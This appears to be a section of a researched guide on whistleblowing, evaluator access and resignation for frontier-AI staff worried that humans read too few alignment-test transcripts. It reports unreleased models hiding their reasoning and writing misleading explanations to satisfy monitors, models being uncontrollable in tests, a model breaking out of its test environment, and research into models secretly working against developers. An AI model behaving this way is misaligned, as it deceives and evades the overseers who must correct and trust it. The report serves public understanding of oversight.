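An engineer in San Francisco can also send a report through the AI Office's tool, but European law may not protect them from an employer in California. A California court would apply California law, which may not count a breach of the EU's AI Act as a violation.

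The directive does not apply in Britain. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is broken. Workers can report to their employer or to a regulator on an official list, but Britain has no dedicated regulator for frontier AI, so an engineer might struggle to find the right one on the list.

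### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York already had a broad whistleblower law before it passed the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects them if they reasonably believe that the employer broke a law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A danger to one person can be enough. Before going to a public body, the person generally has to try in good faith to tell the employer, with exceptions for emergencies.

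New York's RAISE Act doesn't add a separate whistleblower right, but it gives employees more violations to report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

If the engineer worked in New York and the company had published no figure, the report would be more likely to be protected than in California, because the engineer wouldn't need to foresee 50 victims. The report would still have to concern a specific danger, and a weaker test is only indirect evidence of one.

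Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. At a minimum, it creates new legal duties for developers, and employees can check whether their employer meets them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could ask who grades the alignment tests, and might learn without a whistleblower that humans are doing less of the reading. The general Illinois Whistleblower Act, which the state broadened in 2025, protects employees who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

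Connecticut included whistleblower protections for frontier models in a wider AI law that its governor signed in May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. In a new industry, a serious danger may appear before there is a rule against it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

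*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) applies this to the attack on Hugging Face. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned the government, it is unclear whether the employee would have been protected, because allowing such a risk might not have violated any law. California's exception for catastrophic dangers might not have helped either. The attack killed nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, so the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect far more harm than it did.

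Federal law has used the broader standard of a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, but only for government employees. Private-sector workers have federal protection mainly for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. It could protect a Google engineer who reported a false safety claim that misled investors, but not one who reported a danger the company had made no claim about.

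California's narrower rule has some merit because the staff responsible for critical incidents are probably the best placed to judge a danger, and a high threshold spares the attorney general from settling every technical disagreement about testing. However, the threshold requires employees to estimate how many victims there would be from something that hasn't happened. A cautious person may stay silent because nobody can say whether a faulty test could contribute to 5 deaths or 5,000. Like New York's law, California's could require specific evidence of danger without requiring this estimate.

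The table compares who has protection and for what. The federal bill in the last row is not yet law.

| Law | Contractors | Former staff | Dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Labor Code, with SB 53 | No | Unclear if they report after leaving | Only catastrophic ones, and only for covered employees |
| New York's section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific |
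| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Some | Yes | Yes, if someone's health or safety is in danger |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would partly close this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the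 power to act. The Institute for Law & AI considers the bill's most important feature to be its protection for people who report dangers that break no law.

The bill also protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An internal memo like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, about OpenAI's defenses against foreign spies, would probably be protected if the writer sent it to someone with the power to act on it.

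A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, the person could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. Someone who won would get their job back, twice the pay they had lost, and compensation, including legal fees. The company couldn't use an employment contract to take these rights away or to force the dispute into private arbitration.

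The bill's main weakness may be the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), an analysis for AIWI, points out that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly. No comparable federal law requires this. In the engineer's case, the company could say that it had responded to the risk of missed faults by using two graders and having people read 5%. The court would then have to decide whether that was good enough, which is the question the engineer wanted a regulator to examine. Without the phrase, the bill would still require a substantial and specific danger.

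Gitau and colleagues found two other gaps that matter for AI dependence. The bill covers violations of federal but not state law, so if the engineer reported that a company had broken a promise that only SB 53 makes binding, they would have to rely on California's law for protection. The bill also leaves out employees of independent evaluators that test a model without being paid by its developer. These employees might discover that the developer had reported only its best results, but they don't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues recommend covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

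Congress had not passed the bill by November 5, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so employees could not yet rely on its protections. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

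### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. The bill would override state rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents to the Commerce Department and maintain whistleblower protections.

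Anthropic's draft bill apparently would not directly displace state whistleblower laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it lets states legislate on whistleblowers and child protection, and favors state powers where the wording is ambiguous. thezvi quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

State whistleblower laws could still lose some of their effect if Congress removes companies' duties under state law, because conduct that breached those duties would no longer be a violation that an employee can report. Transparency International U.S. (2025) made this argument when it opposed trading federal whistleblower protections for limits on state AI laws. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a critic who estimated that the draft would replace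 almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. California could keep every whistleblower section of its Labor Code but lose its requirement that companies follow their safety frameworks.

The effect on the engineer would depend on which federal duties replaced the state ones. Section 1102.5 protects reports of both federal and state violations. If the new federal law required companies to follow their frameworks, the engineer could report a broken promise of 20% as a federal violation and keep California's protection. If it only required companies to publish frameworks, the same broken promise might no longer be a violation. California's protection for reports of catastrophic danger would be less vulnerable, because the Labor Code has its own definition of catastrophic risk.

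Cimino defended the wider plan, saying Anthropic had long wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in return for a very strong federal standard. Cimino thought national rules made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, and said Anthropic would revise the wording to clarify which powers states kept. This answers the charge that the company wanted to abolish state whistleblower laws, but not the concern that employees would have fewer violations to report.

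In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that states keep their authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. The strongest criticism of its draft federal law came from Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act. He argued that the draft was weaker than the June proposal and in places weaker than existing state law, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't override state laws at all. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticized Anthropic for promoting the draft privately, which he said made it hard for its own staff to object. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

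A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, raises the same problem. The version introduced in July would have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under that version, if the federal rule were weaker, California could keep its rule that companies must follow their frameworks, and an employee could still report a company for breaking it.

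## Speaking to outside evaluators, the press and the public

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to their employer or to a public authority. A current employee of a frontier AI company can also talk to a lawyer, a support body, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public. Some of these can act faster than a regulator, but the employee usually has less protection and has to be more careful about what they share.

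### Lawyers and support bodies

A lawyer is usually the safest first contact. What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is generally privileged, so a court can't normally make the lawyer reveal it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets people give a lawyer a trade secret in confidence, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer may not have this protection if the fall from 20% to 5% broke no rule. It is safer to describe the problem first and let the lawyer decide which documents, if any, to look at.

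AIWI, the group that campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without disclosing confidential information. The engineer could ask how to measure whether two AI graders miss the same faults, without naming a company, a model or a percentage. The answer would show whether the trial with 200 planted faults is well designed.

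Psst, another nonprofit, offers tech workers an encrypted "digital safe" for their information. If several people from one company deposit similar concerns, Psst's lawyers can connect them so they don't have to come forward alone.

Support bodies can also raise a general problem with a company without identifying anyone. For example, AIWI evaluated OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowing policy and discussed its findings with the company's leadership. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy. But a support body can't inspect the company's tests, and what an employee tells it may not be privileged unless the employee is talking to a lawyer who represents them.

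### Evaluators who work with the company

An outside evaluator is more likely than a lawyer to understand the engineer's problem, and may be able to check it. But the evaluator's agreement with the company limits what the evaluator can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under those terms, an evaluator who confirmed the engineer's concern might be unable to tell anyone else.

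Companies also decide what their staff may tell an evaluator. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware, tools and systems. It told its own employees to share information with METR except in certain categories it thought were especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, describes these terms. An Anthropic engineer could probably tell METR that people now read only 5% of the transcripts, since this reveals nothing about a model's architecture, but should check the other exceptions first.

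Outside reviewers can depend on AI too. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment and were much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

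OpenAI set the terms of the review. Fortune (2026) reported that the review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. With more time, the reviewers could have read more of the records themselves, so a company that restricts an outside review may also make the reviewers rely more on AI.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, who worked on OpenAI's safety team, was the company's main technical contact for that review. OpenAI fired him on October 1, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on alignment.

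All three had pushed for more cooperation on safety across the industry. They also worried about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning, which gives people a chance to notice a bad plan. A model with a different design might reason for longer and write down less.

Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Greenblatt. He says OpenAI had authorized him to speak with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from it. Korbak raised concerns internally that METR would not get enough access.

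On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told employees it was investigating a leak.

According to the Journal, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt. The security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

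They say OpenAI gave them different reasons:

| Person | Reason they say they were told | Their answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but using it was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He had permission and removed sensitive details | The same |
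| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported it when she opened a sensitive email by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) includes a post by Korbak, who wrote that he received the reason for his firing only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

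On October 8, they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. The three also asked for clear rules on working with external safety organizations, so that employees wouldn't have to guess what was allowed.

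OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what’s outlined in the letter", Financial Express reported. They denied that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed that companies should commit to keeping models monitorable. The company later described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but did not publish the details.

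Both sides agree that OpenAI was investigating a leak and that Signal came up in the investigation. Korbak confirms that he used Signal with Greenblatt, and he defends disappearing messages as a basic security practice. The sides disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information, which all three researchers deny, and about whether the researchers' safety work contributed to the decision. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

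Wiblin thought the stated reasons were weak and probably a pretext, since OpenAI fired all three people at the same time but gave different reasons. This argument isn't conclusive, because a single leak investigation can uncover separate violations by different people.

OpenAI's silence about the further breach is also hard to interpret. thezvi accepts that a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal, but notes that OpenAI looked worse after Leopold Aschenbrenner said the company had told him exactly which action got him fired in 2024. After that experience, OpenAI might say little whether or not its reasons for the dismissal were good.

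The case shows that an employee can take an argument to an executive and a board member, or have an official role with an evaluator, and still lose their job over how they communicated with an outsider. The engineer should therefore get written permission that names the person, the subject and the channel before talking to an evaluator. METR is a private organization, so California's whistleblower law probably wouldn't protect a report to it. The case can't show whether OpenAI punished the researchers for escalating a concern, and none of it was about AI graders.

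Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain. But even a mistaken belief that OpenAI fired people for talking to evaluators could keep employees from telling evaluators what they know.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI was already planning to bring in more of these evaluators. On September 12, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access," after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on the terms thezvi collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

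| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Much narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Six weeks at first, and no public results about models used only inside the company |
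| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work is the closest to the engineer's concern, so an engineer at OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Transluce will examine the graders.

Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives the evaluators saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavorable.

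The evaluators don't get access to Slack, though. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that this was a glaring gap, because Slack is where employees talk to each other. Evaluators without access have to know what to ask for, whereas a search of Slack might turn up a message explaining why people started reading fewer transcripts.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The engineer therefore can't use Apollo as a confidential channel. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,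 and that evaluators can ask to talk to more people.

Apollo can publish what an approved employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. An approved employee can help by telling Apollo which test record shows the share of transcripts that people read, so that Apollo can request it instead of relying on the conversation.

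News reports on the agreements don't explain who can end one early. But these are short pilots, so OpenAI can end the access by not renewing it, without breaking an agreement or giving a reason. It has said it intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access and with information on how test results affect release decisions.

thezvi welcomed the program because OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thought it fell well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If the company had promised that people would read 20%, a broken promise would fall outside all four assessments unless it also affected something they were examining. All three of the fired researchers criticized the terms. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise"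 that OpenAI wanted to quietly abandon.

On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had, however, secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This right is valuable because readers might otherwise mistake an inconclusive assessment for a pass.

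### Journalists

An employee who talks to a journalist still has a duty of confidentiality. California's whistleblower law doesn't list journalists among those who can receive a protected report. Under the EU directive, someone who goes public is protected mainly if earlier reports led to no proper action in time or the danger is imminent.

Journalists in California can generally refuse to name a source. The source's employer can still search its systems and question its staff, as OpenAI did after the article about Astra. This may affect people who never spoke to a reporter.

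Employees are harder to identify when many of them talk. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in an article about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The sources said the models had sometimes been impossible to control during testing.

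Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the sources thought their companies could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model can be dangerous even if only employees use it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models despite the expense. Anthropic had also delayed a recent model's pretraining to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. In these replies, neither spokesperson disputed that the models had misled their monitors.

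This problem goes beyond AI dependence. If a model writes explanations designed to satisfy people, those explanations may fool a person who reads the transcript as well as the AI graders. The engineer's company would then need both more human reading and evidence from outside the transcript, such as a record of what the model actually did.

Axios had enough sources that it probably wasn't relying on a few people with a grievance, but readers can't tell how many of the sources had seen the tests themselves. Politicians responded quickly to the article. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases on November 30, but the timing alone doesn't show that the article influenced the decision.

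Anonymity would protect the engineer less, because hundreds of people could have voiced general fears like these, but very few know the figures on how much humans read.

### Posting in a personal capacity

Some employees have publicly criticized their companies and kept their jobs, at least for a time. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks were still at Anthropic when they publicly agreed with much of what Jacob Coxon had said. While at OpenAI, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI later fired Korbak and Balesni, but the public evidence doesn't show that their posts contributed to the firings.

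It is usually safer for an employee to post an opinion based on public information than an internal fact. The engineer might write that every frontier company should publish how many alignment-test transcripts people read and how often its AI graders miss the same faults. This would put pressure on the engineer's own employer without revealing its figures. Outsiders can then ask companies for these numbers, and companies with good figures have a reason to publish them.

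A company's whistleblowing policy may not protect someone who speaks to outside evaluators, the press or the public. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith, but it expects them to use the channels listed there. In its summary of the policy, OpenAI also recognizes the right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general.

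Wiblin wants more staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He argues that such pressure has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear losing staff they need. He also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for governments. He may be right about the companies' fear, but it gives an individual little protection, because a company that worries about losing hundreds of researchers may still be willing to lose one.

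### Whether safety staff should keep secrets

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, and people do try to steal it. A few weeks before news of the leak investigation, police arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's sensitive meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. A list of attacks that get past a company's biological weapons filters would be useful to anyone trying to build such a weapon. Leaked transcripts of ordinary tests can also do harm, because future models may learn from them what a test looks like.

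Secrecy can also slow a race between companies. When The Information wrote about Astra's design, Pachocki worried that the article could start an industry-wide rush toward models that nobody can monitor. If someone leaks details of a dangerous technique to warn the public, competitors may also learn that it works.

Leaks also damage trust, because companies give evaluators access on the understanding that they will protect what they see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to make sure outside groups could not view the company's intellectual property. If an evaluator were caught leaking a model's design, companies might restrict access for every other evaluator.

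The main reply is that a company decides for itself what is confidential and has an interest in hiding its failures. Fortune reported that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose an episode involving its agents and a German wiki. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from METR's embedded work. Some of those redactions may have been justified, but readers can't judge that without seeing what OpenAI removed.

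These arguments mostly concern different kinds of information. The share of transcripts that people read, or the number of planted faults that both graders miss, would help the public judge a safety test but be of little use to an attacker. The planted transcripts that got past the graders would show an attacker what works. So the engineer could argue inside the company for publishing the numbers and restricting the transcripts to people with permission to see them.

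Employees shouldn't have to decide alone what they can share, because they can get it wrong. Aschenbrenner removed what he considered sensitive before he shared a document, but OpenAI still treated it as a leak. Balesni also says he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. A company can reduce this risk by listing in advance what staff may not tell an evaluator, as Anthropic did for METR, and by naming someone who can quickly answer questions about the rest.

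## What resigning costs and what it changes

Someone who resigns from a frontier AI company gives up a salary and often a large amount of stock, but must still keep the company's secrets. An employee in the US on an H-1B work visa may also lose the right to stay, since they usually have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Before giving notice, an engineer who gets no useful answer about the graders should work out what they would lose and who would take up the argument after they leave.

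### Stock and exit agreements

AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which vests in stages, usually over several years. An employee who leaves keeps only the part that has vested, so someone who leaves two years into an even four-year schedule keeps half. A private company also generally controls when people may sell their vested shares. For years OpenAI didn't let staff donate their shares to charity. It opened donations to current and former employees with eligible shares in late 2025, according to Field, in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*.

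Two kinds of clause limit what people can say after they leave. A confidentiality clause forbids them to reveal internal information, so the engineer could still call the company careless but couldn't publish the fall from 20% to 5%. A non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticize the company, even on the basis of public information, so calling it careless could be a breach.

OpenAI's use of these clauses led to a public dispute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take vested equity from people who refused to sign. The agreement also forbade those who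 signed from mentioning that it existed.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Within days, the company promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, which meant Kokotajlo would keep the shares he had been prepared to lose. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement clauses, except where a clause bound both sides.

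In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. The signers said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, which would explain the lack of detail, but readers still had little to check.

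Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements too. In July 2024 it promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and it wrote a similar promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy that October. No frontier company appears to publish the exit agreement it uses today, so the engineer should ask for a copy before resigning and check, above all, what happens to someone who doesn't sign. Losing an optional severance payment is much less serious than losing vested shares.

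### Why giving up money makes a warning more credible

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before the first part of his equity would have vested, he told Axios. It would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic went public. How much he gave up is unclear. In October, investors expected the listing to value the company at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*. At that valuation, one millionth of the company would have been worth $1.5 million to $2 million.

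People often dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, because saying a technology is powerful enough to end the world also makes it sound like a good investment. Coxon responded that he no longer gained anything from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Giving up that gain is also evidence of sincerity. Suppose that 20% of people who sincerely fear AI would give up a million dollars to warn about it, but only 2% of people who mainly want attention would. Seeing someone do it would then raise the odds that they are sincere tenfold. It wouldn't make the warning more likely to be correct, since a sincere person can misjudge the danger.

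Coxon's case is less clear-cut because he still held OpenAI stock. At a Stanford event in the autumn, the political scientist Robert Reich asked him why he hadn't given it up. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He has not disclosed the stock's value. The blogger Zvi reported in November that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

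It is hard to tell how the stock would have affected his warning. If he helped cause a slowdown, his shares would probably lose value, so he was arguing against his own interest. If he only convinced investors that OpenAI was building something very powerful, the shares might gain value. Donating them would remove his financial stake, but a pledge to donate costs him nothing until he carries it out.

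A former employee can also be credible without giving up a fortune. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a commentator skeptical of both AI enthusiasts and people who predict doom considered David Robinson a promising witness because he came from outside Silicon Valley's culture and changed his mind after seeing the work up close. But the commentator also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions during his three years there.

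Robinson hired a public relations firm to deal with the attention, but said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that some critics have accused people who resign publicly of taking part in a coordinated campaign for government intervention, and that those people deny it. Hiring publicists doesn't settle the question, since anyone expecting hundreds of calls from reporters might want help.

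### Staying or leaving

Robinson wrote that he could have stayed at OpenAI and fought for changes in its staffing and culture. But he and his colleagues were so busy with the current launch that they had little time for anything larger. Tom's Hardware reports that he considered fundamental change from inside nearly impossible at that speed. He concluded that pressure had to come from outside, and told NPR that the government could make several layers of protection "an expectation", according to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

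His work on OpenAI's safety reports may have made him especially pessimistic about changing the company with good arguments. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that the company kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). An employee in that position can write an accurate report without affecting the schedule.

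Staff may also have no say on some subjects. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about its Pentagon contracts, Altman told them they didn't get to weigh in on particular military operations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. That dispute was about how a customer might use the technology, but executives may listen more to staff on technical questions about testing.

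Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks stayed at Anthropic but said they agreed with much of Coxon's warning, which shows that staying doesn't always require silence. The best argument for staying is that the tests will go ahead anyway, and if everyone who shared Coxon's fears resigned, people with fewer worries would grade the transcripts and write the reports.

Coxon now takes this argument seriously. At Stanford, he said he wasn't sure he had made the right decision, because he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research. He didn't rule out going back. His old job was in pretraining, so he would have had to change teams to do that research.

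In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. He also described a "chilling effect" on those trying to publish research about those risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was suitable to publish (Fortune, 2024). He couldn't speak for everyone who had left. If he was right about the chilling effect, it could have driven people out, and each departure would then have left fewer people to resist it.

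If the engineer resigns over AI dependence, the company could end up depending on AI more. Suppose the engineer is one of the five people who can read transcripts, and the company agrees to the extra 375 hours of reading in the two weeks before the release decision. The five have 400 hours between them, which is enough. If the engineer resigns on March 1 and leaves at once, the other four have 320 hours and can read only 1,280 of the 1,500 extra transcripts. A manager could delay the release or borrow a reader from another team, but giving the remaining 220 to an AI grader would be quicker.

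Robinson's reasons for leaving don't fully apply here. He wanted to change a whole company's culture, which one person can hardly do between launches. The engineer wants a one-week trial with 200 planted faults, which an executive or a committee could approve in an afternoon. It makes sense to stay at least until someone with the power to approve the trial has refused or let the deadline pass. If the company then releases the model without the trial, staying preserves less influence than before, and the engineer may do more good elsewhere. People who leave a company can continue safety work at another organization, as Jan Leike did when he went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Joe Benton did when he went from Anthropic to METR.

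### What followed the resignations of autumn 2026

Coxon posted his announcement on X late on September 8, and it drew more than 115 million views. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours. In *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* (2026), carried by KSAT, the Associated Press later noted that this consensus "came after" the resignation. Business Standard journalist Rishabh Sharma went further in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), calling Coxon's departure the "latest trigger".

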